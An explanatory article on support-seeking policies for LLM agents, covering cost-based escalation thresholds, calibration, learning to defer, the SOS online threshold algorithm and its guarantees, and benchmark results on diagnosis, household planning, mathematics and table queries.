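# When AI agents should ask people or use tools instead of acting alone

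## The choice between acting alone and seeking help

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work toward a goal over many steps instead of answering a single question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a goal into a plan, calls outside software, looks up documents, keeps a memory of earlier steps and often exchanges messages with other agents. Mistakes matter more for an agent than in a chat because an instruction misread early on affects everything the agent does afterwards, and some actions, such as a bank transfer, are hard to reverse.

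An agent can usually get help before it commits to an output. This help may be more information about the case, a person's input, or the result of a tool call (a request to outside software such as a search engine, calculator or database). *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) gives examples of each. A medical assistant with a patient's first description of the symptoms can wait for laboratory results. A household robot with general cleaning skills can ask the resident which items are fragile. An agent with a question about a table can run a database query instead of working out the answer from the text. The categories overlap, since a doctor may supply the laboratory results. All of these kinds of help are called support, and a support policy is the rule for deciding, case by case, whether the agent seeks support or acts alone.

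In traditional decision support, a model advised and a human decided. An agent that asks a person for help reverses these roles, and Kiyani and colleagues point out that this changes the tradeoff. A model's advice was easy to obtain but prone to error, while asking a person takes up their attention but often yields a reliable answer. An agent that asks about everything therefore saves nobody any work, and one that never asks passes its errors on.

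### Keeping the decision or handing it over

An agent that gets support still makes the decision, while an agent that defers hands the decision to someone or something else. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, formalize deferral using a classifier and a "rejector" that chooses whether the classifier or a human expert makes the prediction. Escalation means passing something to a person, and it can be either support or deferral. For example, a triage program might ask a doctor whether the patient takes blood thinners and then decide for itself, or it might forward the whole case for the doctor to decide.

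*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example in which software classifies patients more accurately by asking a physician for information than by choosing which of them should make the decision. Each patient belongs to one of four categories, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The software sees only the first fact, from the vital signs, and the physician sees only the second, from the patient's spoken history. Either fact alone leaves two categories open, so each party is right half the time, and no rule that uses the vital signs to choose between them does better than 50%. If the physician passes the second fact to the software instead, the software classifies every patient correctly.

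The example is extreme, because the two facts never overlap and the software combines them without error. A real agent may use a good answer badly. Deferral avoids that risk but usually means more work for the person, who has to make the whole decision instead of supplying one fact.

### When the helper is always right

The simplest rule for asking uses three quantities: the probability p that the agent's current answer is right, the loss c from asking a person (in money, time or annoyance), and the larger loss w from an uncaught error. It assumes that a right answer causes no loss and that the person always answers correctly. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses this setup. In that paper, the person is right by definition because the agent's task is to predict what the person would have chosen.

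Asking costs c whatever the truth turns out to be. Acting alone costs w in the fraction 1 − p of cases where the agent is wrong, which averages (1 − p) × w. Asking is therefore cheaper when

c < (1 − p) × w, or equivalently p < 1 − c/w.

An agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − c/w, where c is how bad it is to ask a question and w is how bad it is to make an error. If an error is four times as bad as a question, the threshold is 75%. An agent that is 80% sure should then act, because the expected harm from error is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times that of a question. An agent that is 70% sure should ask, because the expected harm is 1.2 times that of a question. The threshold rises to 95% if an error is twenty times as bad as a question and drops to 50% if it is only twice as bad.

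The formula doesn't depend on the agent, so a strong model and a weak one doing the same job should stop and seek help at the same level of confidence, though the weak one will reach that point more often. In practice, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found, language models behave as if they had very different thresholds. The formula assumes that somebody knows both costs and that they stay fixed, but the cost of an error or of an hour of review often varies from case to case.

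A confidence threshold also works as intended only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose an agent always overstates its chances of being right by ten percentage points. A threshold of 75% on its stated confidence is then a threshold of 65% on its real accuracy, and the agent acts on answers that it should have checked. An agent that understates its chances wastes people's time with unnecessary questions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

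Agents can greatly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate these chances before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. If an error does four times as much harm as asking a question, an agent should act alone only when its chance of success is above 75%. An agent that predicts 77% would therefore act, but if its real chance is 22%, acting does about three times as much harm on average as asking. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made on review afterwards, even though the agent had less information, but the difference was not always significant.

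A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help an agent decide when to ask for help. An agent that is right on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. If it asks whenever its confidence is below a set threshold, it will never ask with a threshold of 75% and always ask with one of 85%. Lin and colleagues add that in long tasks, calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole task. They imagine an agent with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time and is rated at 50%. Multiplying the ratings gives a 25% chance that both steps succeed. The real chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails.

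### When the helper can be wrong

People misread questions, and search engines return stale pages. Even a sound objection can throw an agent off a correct course. Once the helper is fallible, help can do two things that matter: it can fix an answer that would have been wrong, and it can spoil one that would have been right. The agent should ask when

(chance of a fix × benefit) − (chance of spoiling × loss) > cost of asking.

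If a right answer earns 50 points and asking for help deducts 5, an agent should ask only when help would raise its accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The change in accuracy is the share of cases in which help fixes a wrong answer minus the share in which it spoils a right one. If help fixes the answer in 20% of cases and spoils it in 8%, the expected gain before the deduction is 10 − 4 = 6 points, so the agent should ask. If help spoils the answer in 12% of cases instead, the gain is 10 − 6 = 4 points, and the agent should keep its own answer. The agent can be equally confident in its own answer in both situations.

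Both percentages are shares of all cases, so they depend on how good the agent already is. Let r be the share of the agent's wrong answers that help corrects, and d the share of its right answers that help spoils. If spoiling a right answer does as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the agent should ask when its confidence p is below (r − c/w) / (r + d). A perfect helper has r = 1 and d = 0, which gives the earlier threshold of 1 − c/w. If an error is four times as bad as a question, and the helper corrects 80% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the threshold falls from 75% to about 61%. In that case, a helper that corrects fewer than a quarter of the errors is never worth asking, however unsure the agent is.

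Help can make an agent less accurate, even when it takes no extra time or money. Suppose a helper repairs 30% of wrong answers and ruins 5% of right ones. If the agent is right 40% of the time, the helper fixes 18 answers in a hundred and spoils 2. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the helper fixes 3 and spoils 4.5, so accuracy falls. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests on real agents, where a second language model acted as a critic and interrupted them mid-task. The interruptions consistently lowered results where the agent usually succeeded, sometimes drastically. Where the agent usually failed, they brought reliable but small gains of about one to three percentage points. The paper recommends estimating the repair and damage rates in a small pilot before switching on any such critic.

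Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured both effects on a much finer scale. They took 1,864 recorded runs of two agents on three benchmarks, went back to every step except the last, intervened there in four ways and let the agent continue to the end. That produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The interventions were a prompt to reflect, feedback from a critic, an action written by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. Only the stronger model counts as outside help in the strict sense, but on a benchmark of simulated apps, all four lowered the average score when used at a random step of a run that would have succeeded. The drop was as large as 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that limits how many successful runs it disturbs beat leaving the agents alone in all 12 settings tested, by 7.8 points on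 average.

In *DSABench* (2026), by contrast, the helper has information that the agent lacks. *DSABench* tests agents that work across several databases. The right database sometimes depends on what the user meant, and the agent may ask one question. Among the cases where it asked, 43.1% to 45.7% went from a wrong choice to a right one, and only 1.6% to 2.5% went the other way. With the values from the example above, the expected gain is 20 or more before subtracting 5 for the question. The results probably differ because a critic mostly goes over material that the agent already had, while the user supplies a missing fact.

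### Doubt that no available help can settle

Low confidence shows that an answer may be wrong, but not that an available helper could correct it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and can pass difficult cases to a doctor. The model performs badly on melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on confidence would pass those on. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide those cases itself despite its doubt. Where the doctor is especially good, the model should pass cases on more readily than its own doubt would suggest. Kiyani and colleagues make the general point that uncertainty, for this purpose, is a joint property of the agent and the helper.

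An agent cannot reliably decide when to seek help from its risk of failure alone, even if that risk is well calibrated. Recalibration changes the risk estimates but keeps their order, so two cases with the same estimated risk still get the same treatment. Yet one may need only a short question to the user, while in the other the agent has already done something irreversible. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents from the same intermediate states with different actions, and trained the same estimator to predict either whether the agent would fail or how much an intervention would help. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, predicting the benefit of intervention instead of failure cut regret, the value lost compared with the best available choice, from 0.51 to 0.09. The improvement was small on two reasoning benchmarks; its size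 depends on how much intervening can change the outcome.

The alternative endings that Li and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. A combination of 14 uncertainty measures was moderately good at telling failing runs from successful ones. But the measures that did this best were no better than the others at picking the step where help would improve the outcome, and for one of the two agents they tended to be worse. The most consistent guide to where help worked was a score based on the model's own judgment of whether its step was right, which was one of the weakest detectors of failure. It was still a poor guide, because its ranking of the steps in a failed run barely matched their ranking by how much help improved the outcome.

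Whether an agent should seek help, and from whom, depends largely on what it lacks. A shopping agent may report low confidence because dozens of shirts fit the description, or because the user wrote "find me a shirt" without giving a color or size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that the agent should proceed with care in the first case and ask the user in the second. The agent can't distinguish these cases with a single confidence number, so Matsnev had agents report both their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete. Only doubt about the request triggered a question. Matsnev tested this on a version of ALFWorld in which half of the requests lacked a necessary detail. Averaged across five models, the combined score for asking when needed, and only when needed, was 73% higher than with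 a prompt that asked for one number.

Lin and colleagues argue that the right step depends on what the agent lacks. If the user has not written down what they want, no search can reveal it, so the agent should ask. If the agent lacks a fact, it should retrieve it or consult an expert, because the user may not know it either, and asking would then try their patience without settling anything. If a tool returns contradictory results, the agent should repeat the query or check a second source. Sometimes the type of gap becomes clear only after a first attempt. In the search tasks of *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), an ambiguous request leads the search engine to return several candidates or none. The agent can then keep searching, ask the user or answer, but only the user's clue narrows the search to the right result.

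### Earlier versions of the problem

The threshold is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input, and showed how the error rate falls as refusals rise. Today a refusal is usually counted as a fraction of an error, which makes the rule 1 − c/w. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) added asking the user as a separate option. Horvitz's program LookOut read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so it is the best choice when the probability falls between two thresholds. Suppose a wanted action is worth 1 and an unwanted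 one 0, asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants to schedule a meeting and 0.6 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants to schedule one and 1 if not. LookOut should then do nothing below 40%, ask between 40% and 75%, and act above 75%. The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, so LookOut should then require a higher probability before acting.

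Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced, replaces that fixed penalty with the helper's expected error on the case at hand. Chow's rule is the special case in which the helper is equally good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag showed that, when asking carries no penalty, the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, also counts larger and more expensive models as experts. Pugnana and colleagues extended the reasoning from deferral to support and replaced the penalty with a budget. If a person can answer questions on only a tenth of cases, the agent should ask on the tenth where the answer would reduce its expected error most. Kiyani and colleagues propose a threshold on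 a closely related quantity, the value of support, which is the probability that help would make the agent's output materially better on that case.

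## One support policy for four kinds of task: how it works

Kiyani and colleagues apply a single rule to medical diagnosis, household planning, questions about tables and mathematics problems, where the agent can ask a stronger solver questions. The rule concerns two outputs, the one the agent would produce alone and the one it would produce with support, whatever kind of support that is. The method therefore needs a way to tell whether the second output is better.

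### Cases where support would have helped

Let x be everything the agent knows when it has to decide. In the diagnosis task, x is the patient's main complaint and first symptoms. The agent drafts an unsupported output, y₀, here a diagnosis. It can keep y₀, or it can seek support, read the new findings and produce a supported output, y₁.

The indicator g is 1 if support made the output materially better and 0 if it did not. Whoever runs the agent chooses the test for this. For tasks with a checkable answer, Kiyani and colleagues set g to 1 only when y₀ is wrong and y₁ is right. A robot's plan is seldom simply right or wrong, so for robot tasks they compare both plans with a reference plan and set g to 1 when the supported plan matches more of it. They also tried a stricter test, in which the supported plan has to reach a fixed quality score, however good the first plan was. When Gemini 2.5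 Flash, a Google model from 2025, decided for itself when to ask, it missed 34% of the helpful cases under the comparison test and 51% under the stricter one.

In these terms, the value of support is the probability that g will be 1, given x and y₀:

val(x, y₀) = P(g = 1 | x, y₀).

The missed-support error is the probability that the agent acts alone, given that support would have helped. Suppose support would help in 200 cases out of 1,000 and the agent acts alone in 60 of those 200. Its missed-support error is 30%, although the 60 cases are only 6% of the total. The other 800 cases don't affect this error, so if the agent asks needlessly in those, only its support rate goes up.

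Kiyani and colleagues then look for the policy that solves this problem:

minimize P(the agent seeks support)
subject to P(the agent acts alone | support would help) ≤ ε.

The operator chooses the cap ε, and doesn't have to estimate how bad an error is compared with a question, as the cost rule in the previous section requires. A hospital that could not say how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than a consultation might still be able to decide that the agent should miss at most one helpful consultation in ten.

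### Why the best policy is a threshold

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy seeks support whenever the value of support is above some fixed threshold. Suppose, for example, that the value of support is 0.6 in the first 100 of 300 cases, 0.3 in the next 100 and 0.1 in the last 100. Support would then help in about 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 cases. If ε is 25%, the policy has to seek support in at least 75 of them.

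Every call for support counts the same, but a call catches an average of 0.6 helpful cases in the first group, 0.3 in the second, and 0.1 in the third. The policy should therefore start with the first group. Calling for support in that whole group catches 60 helpful cases, and calling in half of the second group catches the other 15, for a total of 150 calls.

No other policy can catch 75 with fewer calls. Removing one call from the second group lowers the expected catch by 0.3. Making up that loss takes one call elsewhere in the same group, which saves nothing, or three calls in the third group. Likewise, moving a call from any case to one with a lower value reduces the expected catch, so the policy needs extra calls to get back to 75. The best policy therefore never skips a case while seeking support in another where the value is lower. In the example, it always seeks support when the value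 is above 0.3, never when it is below, and in a random half of the cases where it is exactly 0.3.

A cap on missed support still implies a weight for missed cases relative to calls. With the threshold at 0.3, the last calls each catch an average of 0.3 helpful cases, so the policy in effect treats a missed case as 3.3 times as bad as a call. If the operator tightens the cap to 5%, the policy has to catch 95 cases, so it must also call for support on half of the third group. The threshold drops to 0.1, and each additional catch takes ten calls. The implied weight also changes when the mix of cases changes, even if the cap stays the same. An operator who uses a cap should therefore check occasionally how many calls the last few catches take.

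### Adjusting the threshold as cases come in

In practice nobody knows the value of support in a given case, and the mix of cases drifts. Kiyani and colleagues therefore use a score between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the value, and adjust the threshold after each informative case. They call this algorithm Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking (SOS). It works as a layer around the agent and leaves the agent's own model unchanged. Each case goes through four steps:

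1. The agent drafts y₀, and SOS computes a score s.
2. If s is at or above the current threshold λ, SOS seeks support. If s is below λ, SOS still seeks support with a small probability μ, for example one time in ten. These random calls are the exploration.
3. If SOS does not seek support, the agent keeps y₀, and the threshold and the score stay as they are.
4. If SOS does seek support, the agent produces y₁. SOS compares the two outputs to get g, then updates the threshold and the score.

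Exploration is necessary because the agent learns g only after a call. If the threshold rose above every score, an agent that didn't explore would always act alone, so it would never observe g and the threshold would never change. The agent could be missing every case where a call would help, and its records would not show it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trap in an earlier problem, where a system uses a quick automatic check to accept or reject a model's answers and sometimes runs a thorough one. If the quick check keeps approving everything, the system gets almost no evidence of that check's mistakes. The solution there was also to run thorough checks on a small random share of cases. The exploratory calls have to be random because the method assumes nothing about the order of the cases, and a fixed schedule, such as every tenth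 case, could fall only on cases of one kind.

#### One update, worked through

Let a be 1 if SOS sought support and 0 if it did not. Let p be the probability with which it sought support in this case, which is 1 at or above the threshold and μ below it. (In the previous section p stood for the agent's confidence.) Let b be 1 if the score was below the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a step size η and a target α for the missed-support error, the new threshold is

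λ − η × (g × a / p) × [(1 − p) × b − α].

The threshold changes only after a call that helped. In this example, λ = 0.5, η = 0.05, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.3.

If the score was below 0.5 and a random call showed that support helped, then p = 0.1, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the weight is 1/0.1 = 10. The threshold falls by 0.05 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2, so SOS will seek support much more often. If the score was instead above 0.5 and support helped, then p = 1, the bracket is −0.3, and the threshold rises by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, from 0.5 to 0.515.

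The steps are so unequal because exploration finds only a tenth of the helpful cases below the threshold, so each one found has to count as ten. Dividing by p does this, and statisticians call it importance weighting. The downward step averages 0.03 over all the helpful cases below the threshold, found or not, and the upward step is 0.015, so the two balance when a third of the helpful cases are below the threshold. The agent misses nine tenths of that third, or 30% of all helpful cases, which is the target. Without the division by p, the threshold would settle where the agent misses 75% of helpful cases.

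A single jump of 0.3 is still very large on a scale from 0 to 1, and undoing it takes twenty upward steps. A smaller η makes the threshold steadier but slower to adjust when the cases change.

#### What exploration costs

Suppose support helps in 20% of cases and the score identifies those cases perfectly. An agent that is allowed to miss 30% of them could then seek support in 14% of all cases. With μ = 0.1 the figure rises to 22%, because SOS also makes random calls in a tenth of the cases below the threshold, and most of those calls are useless. Kiyani and colleagues tried five values of μ between 0.05 and 0.7 on the diagnosis task. Larger values brought the error to the target sooner and kept it closer, but also raised the support rate.

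An operator who knows roughly how many cases to expect could explore less on a long run. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. In each round, a classifier either outputs a set of possible labels or asks for the correct label, and it never finds out whether its sets were right. Their method asks in a share of rounds equal to one over the cube root of the total, which is 10% for a thousand rounds and 1% for a million. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall from the target also shrinks with the cube root, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many rounds. They show that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the corresponding rate of learning and choosing more cleverly when to ask does not help, although it might with real data that have some pattern.

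#### Finding out whether support helped

The algorithm assumes that each call reveals whether support helped. This holds in experiments, where the dataset contains the right answer. But an agent in real use that asks a clinician has one diagnosis from before the call and one from after, and may not find out for months which was correct. For reliable helpers, Kiyani and colleagues suggest setting g to 1 whenever support changes the output. This is easy to apply, but it fails when the helper can be wrong. If the helper's advice leads the agent to abandon a right answer, the algorithm counts the call as a success and adjusts the threshold as if support had helped.

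### Where the score comes from

The threshold update steers the error toward the target whatever the quality of the score, but a better score reduces the number of calls needed. If the score is pure noise, the agent must seek support in 70% of all cases to miss no more than 30% of the helpful cases. With a perfect score, 14% would be enough in the earlier example, not counting exploration. Kiyani and colleagues compare three kinds of score.

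The simplest is the agent's own estimate. In the mathematics task, the agent is prompted to estimate how likely it is that an expert's answers to specific questions would lead it to a different, correct answer. This is more useful than asking how sure the agent is, because it covers the benefit of support and not just the risk of error. SOS uses this estimate unchanged and adjusts only the threshold.

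The second kind of score is based on the text of the case instead of the agent's opinion. A separate model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. SOS learns the weights as it runs, so if questions about counting rows in a table tend to need a database query, the weights will come to reflect that. For models whose internal activations are accessible, SOS can use those activations in place of the embedding.

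The third kind of score adds a learned correction to the agent's estimate on the log-odds scale, where 50% is 0 and 20% is about −1.4. If the agent estimates a 20% chance that support would help and the learned correction for that type of case is +2, the score is about 65%. SOS therefore starts closer to the right score when the agent's estimate is informative. When the estimate is misleading, the correction first has to offset it, which is why the second kind of score did better in some of the tests.

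SOS learns the weights by shifting them slightly after each call in the direction that reduces the squared difference between the score and g. The shift is proportional to a/p, so a case found by exploration again counts ten times if μ is 0.1. Calls that did not help count too, and they keep the score low. The paper's pseudocode has g/p in place of a/p. With g/p, only cases where support helped would change the weights, and the score would drift upward everywhere, so the a/p in the main text must be correct.

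The score can also work without the draft y₀. On the diagnosis task, a score based on the patient's description alone led to about as many calls as one that also used the draft diagnosis, while a score based only on the draft did clearly worse. An agent whose drafts are slow or expensive could therefore decide whether to seek support before drafting. When it does seek support, it would still need enough of a draft to judge whether the support made a difference.

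### How strong the guarantee is

Kiyani and colleagues prove that SOS keeps the missed-support error near the target for any sequence of cases, including one that changes over time, and for any score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

α + (1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 ln(4/δ)/(3μN),

where N is the number of cases in which support would have helped, whether or not the agent sought it. The target α has to be below 1 − μ, since exploration alone already catches a share μ of these cases.

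The proof adds up the threshold's updates. Each update equals the step size times an estimate of how far the error is off target, so the sum of the estimates equals how far the threshold has moved from its starting point, divided by the step size. That distance is limited because the threshold can only fall once it passes 1, where every score is below it, and can only rise once it drops below 0, where every score is above it. The average of the estimates therefore approaches zero as cases accumulate. This accounts for the first of the three added terms, and the other two allow for bad luck in the random calls.

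The bound is weak for ordinary values. At 95% confidence, with μ = 0.1 and 1,000 cases in which support would have helped, the square-root term alone is about 0.59. With η = 0.05, the other two terms add about 0.10, so for a target of 0.3 the theorem guarantees only that the missed-support error is at most 0.99. Asking at random one time in ten, without any score, would give an error of about 0.90. With 100,000 helpful cases, the square-root term falls to about 0.06 and the bound becomes useful, at 0.36. If support would help in 4% of all cases, as it did for one of the models on the mathematics task, the agent has to handle about 2.5 million cases to reach 100,000 helpful ones.

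Much of this weakness comes from the proof, not the algorithm. The last lines of the proof round several terms up to shorten the formula. Without that rounding, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.99. The proof also allows for much more random variation than the example would produce. If a third of the helpful cases are below the threshold throughout, the error after 1,000 helpful cases has a standard deviation of only about 0.04. In the experiments, the error settled near its target for all twelve combinations of model and task. Based on those results, an operator with a few thousand cases can reasonably expect the same, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

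The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose 30% of the patients whom support would help are children. A policy that caught every adult case but missed 90% of the children's cases would have an error rate of 27%, which meets a target of 30%. SOS belongs to a family of threshold-tracking methods that can meet their average target by mixing thresholds with very different error rates. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) discuss this weakness in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* and give an algorithm that keeps the average error on target within each of several groups. However, the algorithm requires the outcome of every case, which an agent doesn't see when it acts alone.

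The theorem also puts no limit on the support rate. An agent that always asks never misses anything. The threshold result shows which policy needs the fewest calls, but only for an agent that knows the true value of support. Skalse and colleagues point out that no general limit on inefficiency is possible in their setting, because the correct label might always be the one the classifier ranks least likely. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) does obtain a limit on cost by assuming that the cases are independent draws from one fixed source, though its guarantee on the success rate holds without that assumption. The evidence that SOS has a low support rate is experimental.

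### What the formulation leaves out

#### Harm from support

The indicator g is 0 both when support changes nothing and when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. SOS therefore ranks cases by the chance of a fix and ignores the chance of damage. Suppose that in one case support has a 30% chance of fixing the answer and a 25% chance of spoiling it, and that in another it has a 20% chance of fixing the answer and no chance of spoiling it. SOS ranks the first case higher, even though the net gain is 5 percentage points there and 20 in the second.

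This happens in the paper's data. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, diagnosed 37.4% of cases correctly alone and 36.9% with support. Support corrected a wrong diagnosis in 10.6% of cases, so it must have replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in about 11.1%. Seeking support in every case would have given the agent zero missed-support error but slightly lower accuracy than never seeking it.

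The same group's earlier work dealt with harm, but with the roles reversed. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a person proposes a set of possible answers and an AI system revises it. The method separately limits how often the system drops a right answer that the person had included and how often it fails to add one that the person had left out. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this work to longer exchanges and lets users write their own rules for what counts as harm. SOS could add a similar second cap, on harm, without collecting more data, since the comparison of y₀ and y₁ that gives g also shows whether support made the answer worse. But if the cases that support is most likely to fix are also those it is most likely to damage, as with an unreliable helper and a hard question,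 there might be no policy that satisfies both caps.

Kiyani and colleagues mention another extension, which replaces the yes-or-no indicator with a measure of how much support adds. If that measure can be negative, its expected value is the net gain, and a policy can rank cases by it. But the missed-support error would need a new definition, because it is a share of the cases where g is 1.

#### Unequal costs

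SOS counts every call as one and every missed case as one. A two-second database query adds as much to the support rate as a page to a surgeon in the middle of an operation, and a missed stroke counts no more than a missed cold. This may be close enough for a single task with a single helper, but not within a hospital.

The exchange argument also applies to this situation if someone can supply figures for the time or other resources that each request for support takes. The policy should rank cases by the value of support divided by those resources. A question with a value of 0.4 that takes a doctor ten minutes catches 0.04 helpful cases per minute. One with a value of 0.2 that takes one minute catches 0.2, so it should come first. If errors differ in severity, the policy should multiply the value by the severity before dividing.

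A policy with explicit penalties for asking and for errors can also take into account when in a task the agent asks. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small model that can hand a problem over to a larger one while it is still writing its answer. Once the answer is complete, the small model should hand over if its chance of being right is below h − c/w, where h is the larger model's accuracy, c is the penalty for a handover and w is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the larger model is always right, this is the threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use. If it is right 90% of the time and an error is four times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 65%. Earlier in the answer, finishing alone would also mean generating all the remaining steps, which is a reason to hand over sooner. But a few more steps may show whether the small model is on the right track, which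 is a reason to wait. Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold on the chance of success, but one that can change from step to step. SOS makes a single decision for each case, so it has no such changing threshold.

#### Several helpers

SOS decides only whether to seek support, but an agent often has several sources of support to choose from. Running a separate copy of SOS for each source would not solve this. If a web search and an expert would both correct the same mistake, each copy would learn that its own source is valuable in such cases, and the agent would use both when one was enough.

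The method of Gollapudi and colleagues chooses among several options, each with its own cost and success rate. It keeps a weight that rises after each failure and falls after each success. It scores each option as its estimated cost minus the weight times its estimated success rate, and picks the option with the lowest score. Suppose a search costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time, and an expert costs 5 and succeeds 95% of the time. At a weight of 5, the method picks the search, which scores 1 − 3 = −2, while the expert scores 5 − 4.75 = 0.25. If repeated failures raise the weight to 20, it picks the expert, which scores 5 − 19 = −14, while the search scores 1 − 12 = −11.

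Two of the algorithm's assumptions fit agents poorly. The first is that one option always succeeds, as when a ride-hailing company notifies every available driver about a request. Few agents have a helper that reliable. The second is that the algorithm gets feedback on whether each choice succeeded, even when it chose little or no support. A ride-hailing company soon knows whether a driver accepted, but an agent that keeps its own diagnosis often gets no further feedback on it. A version for agents would therefore again need random calls for support, spread across every helper on the list.

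## What that policy achieved in diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and database queries

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on four tasks, with three models in turn as the agent: Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They compared each agent's answers with and without support. The results show how much support could help each model and how well the model chose when to ask for it.

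### What the helpers supplied

The patients in the diagnosis task come from *DDXPlus*, a computer-generated dataset by Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) that covers 49 diseases related to coughs, sore throats and breathing problems. One patient is a 79-year-old woman with stabbing chest pain that gets worse with exertion, which sounds like a heart problem. The correct diagnosis is a collapsed lung, and support could reveal that she smokes, has had a collapsed lung before and has relatives who have had one. Kiyani and colleagues describe the support as answers to follow-up questions, examination findings and laboratory results. However, the dataset contains only symptoms and medical history, so the agents probably received mainly what a patient could have told them.

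In household planning, the agent receives a task and writes a list of steps for a robot. The tasks come from *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018), for which paid online workers wrote such plans. The plan for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down, and watch. As support, the resident tells the agent about object locations and constraints, for example that the television is in the bedroom.

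The mathematics problems come from high school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) grades 12,500 of them from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and Kiyani and colleagues used those at levels 4 and 5. The agent could ask DeepSeek, a stronger model, up to three questions. DeepSeek was instructed not to solve the whole problem or state the final answer. For example, an agent might need the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13 and ask which theorem applies. DeepSeek could reply that 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1, so only the remainder of 100 divided by 12 matters. The agent would still have to work out that 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 9.

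In the database task, the agent answers a question about a table and can write and run queries instead of relying on its own reading. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced the dataset, WikiSQL, which was built from about 24,000 Wikipedia tables. For example, one table lists players drafted by Canadian football teams, and the question is how many teams "are from York College". The query counts the rows with York in the college column and returns 2.

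### Accuracy with and without support

The table gives the results as percentages. "Helped" is the share of cases in which support improved the output, and "harmed" is the share in which it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The last two columns show the agent's support rate and missed-support error when it chose whether to ask.

| Task | Agent | Right alone | Right with support | Change | Helped | Harmed | Asked | Missed |
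|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.4 | 36.9 | −0.5 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 23.4 | 70.8 |
| Diagnosis | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 76.5 | +26.7 | 34.1 | 7.4 | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Diagnosis | GPT-4o-mini | 44.1 | 54.7 | +10.6 | 20.3 | 9.7 | 54.0 | 27.6 |
| Database queries | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2 | 74.4 | +14.2 | 24.0 | 9.8 | 76.4 | 10.8 |
| Database queries | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4 | 76.5 | +13.1 | 19.0 | 5.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 |
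| Database queries | GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 79.3 | +8.5 | 16.7 | 8.2 | 30.0 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.4 | 66.6 | +9.2 | 16.8 | 7.6 | 28.4 | 71.4 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.8 | 92.2 | +1.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 65.4 | 14.3 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 60.6 | 68.4 | +7.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 53.4 | 36.9 |
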